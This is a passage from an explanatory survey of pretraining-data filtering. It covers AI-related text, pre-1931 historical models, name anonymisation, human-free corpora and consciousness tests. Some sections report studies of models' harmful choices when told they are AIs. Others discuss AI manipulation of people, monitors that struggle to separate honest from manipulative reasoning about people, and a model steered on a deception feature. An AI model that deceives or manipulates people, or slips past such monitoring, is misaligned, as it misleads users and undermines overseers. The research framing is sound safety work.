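There are some indirect signs that the filtered model had weaker expectations about AI. In a personality test whose prompts also told the models they were AIs, its answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. As a result, it scored worse on psychopathy and other dark traits, although it had chosen fewer harmful actions in the main test. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an "AI system" should behave.

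After fine-tuning, adding "You are an AI assistant" to the prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate of harmful choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions, and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's rate rose by only about one point on each. The label may have meant less to a model trained on less text about AI. However, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs didn't react to the label either, even though its training included the most text about AI.

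Follow-up work has concentrated on the invented documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added about 340 million tokens of them to the training of a model similar to o4-mini. On the same questions, the documents had a smaller effect than in the original study. In most tests of ordinary chat and of models acting as agents, it made no consistent difference whether the AIs in the documents had behaved well or badly. OpenAI didn't filter any text, and nobody seems to have repeated the original study's filtering.

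### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Training a model only on old text avoids having to recognise documents about AI. Several groups have built such models, mostly to study the past or to test whether a model can predict events it hasn't read about. Their training text should contain no documents about modern AI and no passing mentions of it, unless later text leaks in.

The largest model in a 2026 comparison is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights that they trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913.

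Both groups found that later knowledge had leaked in, often through wrong dates. Library catalogues may date every volume of a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from 1920 can be listed as one from 1882. Modern editors also add introductions and footnotes to old books, and libraries add stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. TimeCapsuleLLM, another model, was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 but still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

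Software can introduce modern knowledge too. Levine and colleagues found that recent AI systems for transcribing scanned pages tend to insert modern facts. They also used Claude models to grade talkie's answers during fine-tuning and to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles. To limit such influence, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM on answers built almost entirely from words in an old source passage, although Claude wrote some of the questions.

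### What leaked through

TypewriterLM's text should end in 1913, but it answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic on November 27, 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a likely source, a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. A passage there mentions that the republic was declared on October 18, 1918. The model gave the right year but a different day. (The usual date is October 28.)

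The filter should have excluded this whole volume. But because the book is about minerals, the passage was closer to an incidental mention in the model's training data. An earlier version of TypewriterLM also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a misdated volume of the journal of the US House of Representatives. Luo and colleagues didn't retrain the model without these volumes, so other passages may have contributed.

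Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and listed three of his laws, but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. As in medicine, the model seems to have learned the broad facts but not all the details.

A version of talkie with 7 billion weights had learned about Roosevelt, and the version with 13 billion had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding, from invented biographies, that larger models need fewer mentions to learn a fact. But Levine and colleagues don't say whether both versions were trained on the same text.

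### Measuring the leaks

One test measures how poorly a model predicts a description of an event, using its loss per byte of text. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed little change from decade to decade. Levine and colleagues found a rise similar to TypewriterLM's when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*.

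This shows that the cutoff had a large effect, but it can't rule out leaks. If a few of the events had appeared in the training data, they would barely change an average over a thousand. Descriptions of later events also contain newer words, which would be harder for the model to predict even if it had learned what happened.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly. They took events from Wikipedia's timelines and kept the 1,744 that Gemini, a modern model, could explain and date correctly. They asked each historical model what each event was and when it happened. Gemini judged whether each answer contained at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question.

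| Model | Weights | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero on later events means little, because it could hardly recall events from before its cutoff either. Talkie's results are more informative. It gave a correct detail for about nine of the 1,025 later events, roughly one-sixtieth of its rate for earlier ones. For TypewriterLM, the fraction was about one thirty-fourth. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, talkie got 34.5% of the earlier events and none of the later ones, while TypewriterLM got 6.2%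 of the earlier events and one later event.

These rates probably miss some leaks. Talkie scored zero on the stricter test, although its builders had already shown that it had information about Roosevelt's presidency, and it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in a previous run of the test. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war, yet its builders report that it can give details of one. A model may produce a leaked fact in answer to one question and not another, so a test with one question per event will find only some of the leaks.

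Nobody has counted how much later text remained in either corpus, so these experiments can't show how many mentions a model needs to learn a fact. But even though careful builders removed whole documents by date, enough later text remained to teach the models some famous facts.

### Artificial minds in old books

Even a perfect date filter wouldn't remove the idea of an artificial mind. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) discusses whether machines could become conscious and is old enough for either corpus. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is too late for TypewriterLM's corpus but not for talkie's. A model could learn from such books that a machine might think and talk.

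The date filter instead removes knowledge of how people later built such machines. When a user asked talkie about digital computers, it described people who do sums on their fingers, because "computer" then meant a person who calculated for a living.

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could infer anything about programming. They gave the models several example programs in Python and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models solved a few, and larger ones did better, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places. One of the models, Talkie, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This required some grasp of how to undo an operation, but working out what a language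 model is would require much more.

Historical models are also hard to compare with modern ones, because their training text differs in much more than how it covers AI. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of compute, and the twin did better on most standard tests. Leaving out questions about things after 1930 only halved the gap, and Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects explain the rest. If talkie and its twin behaved differently when told they were AIs, the missing AI text would be only one of many possible reasons.

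The experiment by Tice and colleagues isolates AI text much better, since the two corpora were mostly the same. But it leaves in neutral mentions of AI and robots, which could be enough to teach a model that chatbots exist and answer questions.

### Could such a model work out that it is an AI?

No one seems to have published a test of this. When Tice and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, they began every question by telling the model that it was an AI. The fine-tuned models answered some questions without that label, but many of the situations still revealed that the model was an AI, for example by mentioning "your successor model".

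Fine-tuning also undid part of the filter. It used 2.15 million conversations, including about 300,000 from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. A model that didn't know what a chatbot is could learn it from those conversations.

Research suggests that in ordinary models, most AI self-description comes from fine-tuning. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of small models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Standard chatbot denials of consciousness were almost absent from the trillions of tokens of pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of fine-tuning conversations. Fine-tuning on those conversations made first-person AI language the default.

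That default was fragile, as the fine-tuned models mostly went back to their earlier behaviour when Šekrst left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. A fine-tuned model described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary, but produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI. So it had learned how an AI narrator might sound without applying this to itself. The largest of these models had 1.4 billion weights, and Šekrst cautions that larger assistants with more fine-tuning might behave differently.

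*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can recognise text they generated, but models that have only been pretrained cannot. If an unfiltered model doesn't identify itself as an AI before fine-tuning, we would learn little about the filter from a filtered model's failure to do so.

In one anecdote, from the post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, talkie replied that it was an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton. The question invited a human answer, so this is weak evidence that talkie takes itself for a person. It also doesn't place itself at a consistent date. In another anecdote, Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* quotes it naming James Buchanan as the current US president, though he left office in 1861 and its training text runs to 1930.

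*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test of self-knowledge in which a model is told to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. But the prompt mentions AI as one of two possibilities, and a fine-tuned model could pass because it learned the answer from its fine-tuning conversations.

A better test would fine-tune filtered and unfiltered models on the same conversations, none of which mention AI, and then ask each model open questions about what is producing its answers. The researcher could give both models the same clues, such as the speed of the replies or that thousands of people are talking to the same speaker at once. If only the unfiltered model concluded that it was an AI, the filter would have removed something the other model needed to reach that conclusion. If both did, the text left after filtering must have been enough, either because some mentions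 of AI remained or because the model could infer the answer without them.

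## Humans and minds as the filtered subject

Text about people is even harder to remove than text about AI. People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and most of it is about themselves, each other or things they use. Even so, some researchers want to build AI that knows as little as possible about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for studying such systems in the essay "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019). Others have tried to remove only people's names, or proposed removing only talk of consciousness.

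### Why build an AI that knows little about people?

The main reason to filter out text about humans and minds is to prevent manipulation. To deceive someone, a system has to predict what that person will believe, so a system that has learned little about people should be bad at it. It could still be useful, because designing a protein or solving an equation requires little knowledge of human behaviour.

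*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists other drawbacks of AI systems that contain models of humans. One is that human judgment stops being an independent test. An engineer's approval of a bridge is good evidence that the bridge is sound if the system that designed it knows nothing about engineers, but weaker evidence if the system has learned what engineers like to see. A bug is also more likely to make a system pursue suffering if the system has a concept of suffering. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious and able to suffer.

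Garrabrant has since put more weight on monitoring. Suppose researchers had a tool that could detect roughly what a system was reasoning about. It might easily distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. A developer could therefore forbid all reasoning about people, but passing mentions would make that rule hard to enforce. A model can better predict the words after "Diaz believes" in an engineering report if it represents Diaz and Diaz's opinion, so the tool would keep flagging harmless text.

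Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who has debated the idea with Garrabrant, thinks other approaches to safety are far more likely to work. He expects that learning good reasoning from people will be much easier for a system than discovering it from scratch. Developers may also want to judge how a system reached an answer, and their feedback would reveal a lot about how people think. Finally, a system far more intelligent than people could learn about them quickly from the world around it, if its goals gave it a reason to. Filtered chess models relearned a missing skill quickly, which makes this last objection more plausible.

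Garrabrant accepts that the approach only postpones part of the problem, because an AI will eventually have to take account of what people value. He sees its risks as different in kind from those of the usual approaches and thinks researchers should study both.

### Names, people and minds

"Knowledge of people" covers at least three layers, and a filter can remove one while leaving the others.

- **Named persons.** This layer includes facts about particular people, such as where Marie Curie was born.
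- **People as a kind.** A model can know that people have two hands, sleep at night, hold jobs and use stairs without knowing anyone's name.
- **Mental states.** Words such as "want", "believe" and "said" tell a model that people have aims and opinions, which may be wrong and which they can share or hide.

Different reasons for filtering concern different layers. A developer worried about privacy needs to remove the first layer. Manipulation depends mostly on the third and partly on the second, because a system can deceive a stranger without knowing the stranger's name. Proposals to test AI for consciousness concern one part of the third.

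### A bridge inspection, filtered

This invented passage comes from a report on a bridge. Bold marks words that refer directly to people or to what they do, think or say. Italics mark words for things that reveal something about people's bodies or habits.

> Girder 4 has lost 3 mm of steel near the east bearing. **Diaz believes** that *road salt* caused the damage. The *handrail* beside the *footpath* is 1.1 m high and loose at one end. Two **cyclists said** it moved when **they leaned** on it. Water collects below the drain after heavy rain. The **crew wants** to close one *lane* on *Sunday*, when *traffic* is light.

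Of the 65 words, 8 are in bold and 7 are in italics. Of these 15, only "Diaz" belongs to the first layer. "Believes", "said" and "wants" belong to the third, and the other 11 belong to the second.

| Filter | What survives | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Drop documents that are mainly about people | The whole passage | 65 |
| Drop documents that mention a person at all | Nothing | 0 |
| Drop sentences with a word in bold | The sentences on the girder, the handrail and the water | 34 |
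| Drop sentences with any marked word | The sentences on the girder and the water | 20 |
| Hide words in bold | Everything else, including "▢ ▢ that road salt caused the damage" and "Two ▢ ▢ it moved when ▢ ▢ on it" | 57 |
| Hide all marked words | Everything else, including "The ▢ beside the ▢ is 1.1 m high" and "The ▢ ▢ to close one ▢ on ▢" | 50 |

Hiding words keeps the most text, but the blanks still give information. In "▢ ▢ that road salt caused the damage", the grammar shows that something holds or states an opinion about the damage. If software fills every gap with the same marker, a model will often see that marker before opinions, plans and complaints, and could learn to treat it like a word for people. Loss masking would hide even less, because the model would still read every word.

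The unmarked words also contain clues. A rail 1.1 m above a path suggests that whatever uses the path is taller than that, or at least tall enough to fall over a lower rail. One report proves little, but a large corpus would also give the dimensions of steps, doors, chairs and tools. A model might combine thousands of these dimensions to estimate how big people are, as GPT-3.5 combined distances to identify the coded cities. However, it would have to form the idea of a person from nothing.

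Marking more words would help only up to a point, because a strict enough filter would have to delete the passage. "Damage" implies that somebody wants the bridge intact, "3 mm" implies that somebody measured it, and even the choice of what to report reveals what inspectors care about.

### How common are these words?

Standard frequency lists of English place "say", "know", "think", "want" and "people" among the hundred most common words, along with most personal pronouns. Because these lists count words rather than meanings, they miss indirect references to people, such as a mention of a handrail, and they count "says" the same way in "the sign says" and "the cyclist says".

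Counts of named things show how dense the first layer is. Gottesman and colleagues labelled about one mention for every nine tokens in Wikipedia. This count includes places and things as well as people, but not verbs such as "believe".

A simple calculation shows why such common words defeat a document filter. If a share r of words reveals something about minds, and these words are spread at random, the chance that a text of n words contains none of them is

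$$(1-r)^n$$

| Share of words that reveal a mental state | 20-word sentences with none | 500-word pages with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.7% |

Both rates are invented, but the second is modest for ordinary prose. At that rate, a filter that dropped every page with such a word would delete more than 99% of the corpus, while a sentence filter would delete 18% and a token filter 1%. In real text such words cluster, so the true losses would be smaller. In the bridge passage, half of the sentences have no word in bold, whereas the formula predicts about a quarter. A document filter for mental states would still delete most of the corpus, just as one for check would delete the 91% of chess games in which check occurs.

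### Replacing every name

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough experiment on the first layer. They wanted models that rely on the text they are given rather than on facts memorized in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

The researchers ran name-recognition software over the whole training corpus and replaced each person's name with a numbered label, such as PERSON184. Each name keeps its label throughout a document, so a model can follow who did what, but the numbering restarts in the next document. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different labels even in the same document, because the software doesn't link the two names to the same man. The researchers also replaced the names of places, organisations and other things, but left dates, numbers and pronouns in place.

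They trained models in pairs, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. The models had 135 million to 3 billion weights and were trained on up to 20 billion tokens. They then trained each model further on every test. The models trained on anonymised text received anonymised questions, and software put the real names back into their answers. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-weight models trained on 20 billion tokens.

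| Test | Original text | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (LAMA), no passage supplied | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), no passage supplied | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| Facts (LAMA), with a passage | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 75.0% | 80.7% |

The anonymised model could answer almost no questions without a passage, but it did better than the ordinary model when given one. It also scored higher at checking claims against evidence and estimated its own confidence more accurately.

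The name-recognition software missed 10 to 13% of names, and Cohen and colleagues take the near-zero scores as evidence that the models learned very little from the names it missed. But if they also anonymised the questions in this test, as their method requires, the scores aren't evidence of that, because nobody can answer "Where was PERSON1 born?" without a passage, however many facts they have memorised. A fairer test would use real names in the questions and focus on people whose names the software often missed.

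Leaving a tenth of the replies to check in the chess data restored much of the skill, so missing this share of names could matter. But Cohen and colleagues think the missed names are mostly rare ones. Facts about a rarely mentioned person may not appear often enough for a model to learn them, as happened with the biographies that Gu and colleagues invented.

The gains with a passage may also be smaller than they look. Each label is a single token that shows whether it stands for a person, so the answer to a "who" question has to be one of a few PERSON tokens in the passage. The ordinary model has to find a name among all the other words and may have to produce it as several tokens. Cohen and colleagues tried other ways of altering the training text, such as hiding random tokens or shuffling names. These hardly improved on the ordinary model, but none of them would have made the answers as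 easy to pick out.

Some facts about particular people also remain. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that identifies the 44th president by description alone. The dates they left in would also help identify people. A sentence in which PERSON3, born on 14 March 1879, publishes a theory of relativity in 1905 still describes Einstein. A model could connect the birth date with the theory without connecting either to his name, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models connected employers with birth dates.

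Anonymising the text leaves the other two layers intact, since it still describes people working, eating, lying and changing their minds. A label such as PERSON184 may make it easier to learn about people as a kind, because it marks every named person as a person. The pronouns "she" and "he" also remain, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn gender biases from them. The method might protect someone's privacy, but it does little to prevent manipulation.

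### Pictures without people

Image collections have an equivalent of passing mentions. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. Most of its categories are things other than people, but people often appear in the pictures by chance, for example holding the fish or sitting on the bench. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) marked and blurred the faces, the equivalent of applying a token filter. Models trained on the blurred pictures recognised objects almost as accurately, losing at most 1 percentage point. What they learned was equally useful for other tasks, including classifying the attributes of faces.

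*PASS* (2021) applied the equivalent of a strict document filter to images. Its dataset contains no pictures with people in them, and models learned from it without labels. Leaving out people had almost no effect on how well the models did at later tasks. Removing the pictures with people from ImageNet also had almost no effect, so the result doesn't depend on other differences between PASS and ImageNet. The PASS models even did as well as ImageNet-trained ones on dense pose prediction, in which a model matches each point on a person in a photograph to a point on a human body.

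The result shows that a model can learn the human body quickly once it has learned edges, textures and shapes from other things. It doesn't show that the models already knew what people look like from pictures of chairs and coats, because a model has to train on pictures of people after its main training to learn dense pose prediction. Such quick learning is discouraging for a developer who wants a model to stay ignorant of people, but good news for one who only wants to keep strangers' photographs out of a dataset.

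A filter that removes people is harder to build for text than for photographs, because photographs without people, such as one of an empty bridge, are common, while prose with no trace of a person is rare. Removing all other prose would change the kinds of writing the model learns from.

### Training without talk of consciousness

A language model's claim to have feelings is weak evidence that it does, because it was trained on text in which millions of people say the same thing. *If They're Conscious, Will They Tell Us?* explains this with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but experience nothing. A world containing only zombies would not have invented words for experience, but a zombie raised among ordinary people could learn to use those words correctly, and a language model may be in the same position.

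Several people have therefore proposed keeping talk of consciousness away from an AI and seeing whether the subject comes up anyway. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner describe such a test in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. Developers would first "box in" the AI, cutting it off from the internet and from knowledge of the world, especially of neuroscience and conscious experience. These restrictions would only have to last until the test was over.

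Examiners would then look for ideas that seem to come from having experiences. According to Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, these include souls, ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies. A being that knows its own experience can easily imagine waking up in another body. Schneider argues that if an AI grasped this idea without having read about it, its understanding would have to come from its own experience. In the most demanding version of the test, the AI must come up with such an idea unprompted.

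Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a variant in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). The training data would cover only simple things, such as a ball, a castle or a toy, and teachers would never discuss their inner experience beyond its surface. Someone would then explain consciousness to the AI. Sutskever would be impressed if it replied, "I've been feeling the same thing", and said it hadn't known how to put the feeling into words. He thought the experiment would have to wait until AI could learn from much less data.

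The two tests can fail in different ways. An AI that raises the subject unprompted gives stronger evidence, but a conscious AI might never think to raise it. In Sutskever's test, the AI only has to recognise a description, but it could agree for other reasons, perhaps because its teachers tended to reward agreement.

#### What a leak does to the test

The evidential value of a pass depends on how much more likely a conscious system is to pass than an unconscious one:

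$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{p(\text{pass} \mid \text{conscious})}{p(\text{pass} \mid \text{not conscious})}$$

Suppose half of conscious systems would pass, and 1% of unconscious ones would pass by luck. A pass then multiplies the odds of consciousness by 50. If text the filter missed teaches the concept well enough for 40% of unconscious systems to pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.25. Leaks therefore most weaken the evidence from a pass, which is the result people would find most interesting.

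Failing the test is weak evidence against consciousness in either case. With the first set of numbers, it roughly halves the odds. *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* supports the test but also notes that a system could be conscious without passing it.

Ordinary language makes such leaks very likely. A filter that deletes every page containing "consciousness" or "sentience" can still leave in "she wondered whether he remembered", which describes two private states of mind. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) predicts that a model would not discuss consciousness if the term were absent from its training data. That may be true of the word, but it is less likely to be true of the idea, which a model could assemble from sentences about dreams, pain, fainting and pretending to be asleep. The paper suggests a possible experiment with WikiBERT, a model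 trained mainly on Wikipedia, but acknowledges that Wikipedia has articles on consciousness.

Nautilus raises another difficulty, the "audience problem" of its title. People sceptical enough to want such a strict test will probably also suspect that an unconscious system could pass it, while less sceptical people may not need it. Leftover mentions make this worse because they offer a specific alternative explanation for every pass.

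#### Attempts to run it

*Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness*, a LessWrong post, proposes training a language model this way. The team would like to train a model with about a trillion weights, because a research group they cite sees interesting signs of introspection only above 70 billion. They estimate $3 million to $30 million for computing and about $1 million for preparing the data. An independent tester would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter, and the team would publish both the filtered text and the removed text. They would start with a much smaller trial.

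The filter's scope is undecided. If it covers pain and pleasure, it isn't clear what to do with a biology textbook that describes how an organism reacts to harmful stimuli. Someone replying to the post points out that fiction is full of people wondering, wanting, remembering and deceiving. Removing all of this would drastically change the corpus, but a weaker filter would leave the concept of a mind in. Another person replying predicts that a thoroughly filtered model wouldn't understand the questions, and that any other model's answers would mostly reflect what the filter missed.

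One person in the discussion has trained models with around 3 billion weights and plans larger ones with 8 billion. Making sure the filters catch everything has been quite difficult. The worry is that, after a positive result, somebody will search the training text and find documents about consciousness that the filter missed. No results seem to have been published.

That researcher also plans to avoid asking whether the model is conscious, since a properly filtered model wouldn't know the word. The questions would instead look for odd intuitions that people have about their own experience. For example, people find it meaningful to ask whether someone else might see red where they see green, and whether a mind could exist without its body. These questions don't depend on the missing vocabulary, but the intuitions can still leak through the filter. A story in which a prince wakes up in a beggar's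 body contains the second intuition without any word that a filter for consciousness would look for.

A control could measure how much of the result comes from the leak. One option raised in the post is to train a second model with a different concept filtered out, and one reply suggests using love and doing that experiment first. If the models recovered love and consciousness about equally well, the likely explanation would be that models can rebuild familiar concepts from the remaining text. If they recovered consciousness much more easily, that would be harder to explain, although consciousness might leave more traces in the text than love does.

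The filtered model could be informative even if it never passed a test. The post describes an experiment in which a model claimed to be conscious when researchers turned down an internal feature linked to deception, and denied it when they turned the feature up. The model might have been conscious and treated its denials as lies. Or it might have learned from its training text that nearly everyone who writes is conscious, so that denying it resembled lying. Repeating the experiment on a model trained without talk of consciousness could help distinguish these explanations, if the filter also removed the habit of treating every writer as someone with a mind. That habit is one of the hardest things to remove because it underlies ordinary phrases like "I think" and "we found".

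### Code, mathematics and games

Another way to avoid the problem is to train on material that has little to do with people in the first place. Computer code looks promising, but programmers put people into it constantly. Here is an invented example:

```python
# Priya wanted to waive late fees for students
def late_fee(user_age, days_late):
    return 0 if user_age < 26 else 2 * days_late
```

The comment names a person, states what she wanted and mentions a group of people. The function's name refers to a social practice, and "user_age" shows that users get older. Since the computer ignores comments and doesn't care what things are called, software can strip all of this out automatically:

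```python
def f(a, b):
    return 0 if a < 26 else 2 * b
```

The second version gives exactly the same results, which makes code unusually easy to filter by token. Hiding "believes" in the bridge report destroys part of the meaning, but a developer can verify that filtering the code removed nothing required to run it. The remaining rule, which changes at 26, reveals almost nothing about people by itself. Larger programs reveal more. A calendar program has to include the seven-day week, and payroll software contains much of the structure of working life. The messages a program displays to its users are also ordinary sentences, and removing them would change what the program does.

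School mathematics has a similar problem. "Ann has 12 apples and gives a third of them to Ben" contains two names, ownership and a gift. A developer could replace it with 12 − 12/3, but the model would then get no practice in turning a situation into an equation. Formal proofs, which mathematicians write in a language that software can check, don't need such stories. They still contain theorems named after mathematicians, but software can rename those as easily as variables.

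A model may still learn about people after every word about them is removed from its training data, because it may still be predicting what people do. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on moves, and the models learned to predict the reply a human player would choose. To do that well, a model has to learn what people tend to notice and overlook. The same applies to code that people wrote and proofs that people chose to work on, although these probably reveal much less about manipulation than a novel does.

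Training on games that a program plays against itself avoids this, because the data contains no human habits. Garrabrant says this works for Go and thinks something similar might be possible for parts of mathematics and physics, where software can check an answer or simulate an experiment. He is unsure how to get from there to a practical invention such as a reliable brain scanner. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can do valuable science without training on prose. But it was built for one kind of problem, and Shah doubts the approach would produce good scientific reasoning in general.

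A system trained this way would also be hard to instruct. It wouldn't understand a request in English, so its users would have to write each problem in formal terms, such as the rules of Go or a set of equations. For a bridge, they would have to specify the loads, the height of the railings and how much risk of collapse to accept. Each of those numbers would contain information about the people who would use the bridge.
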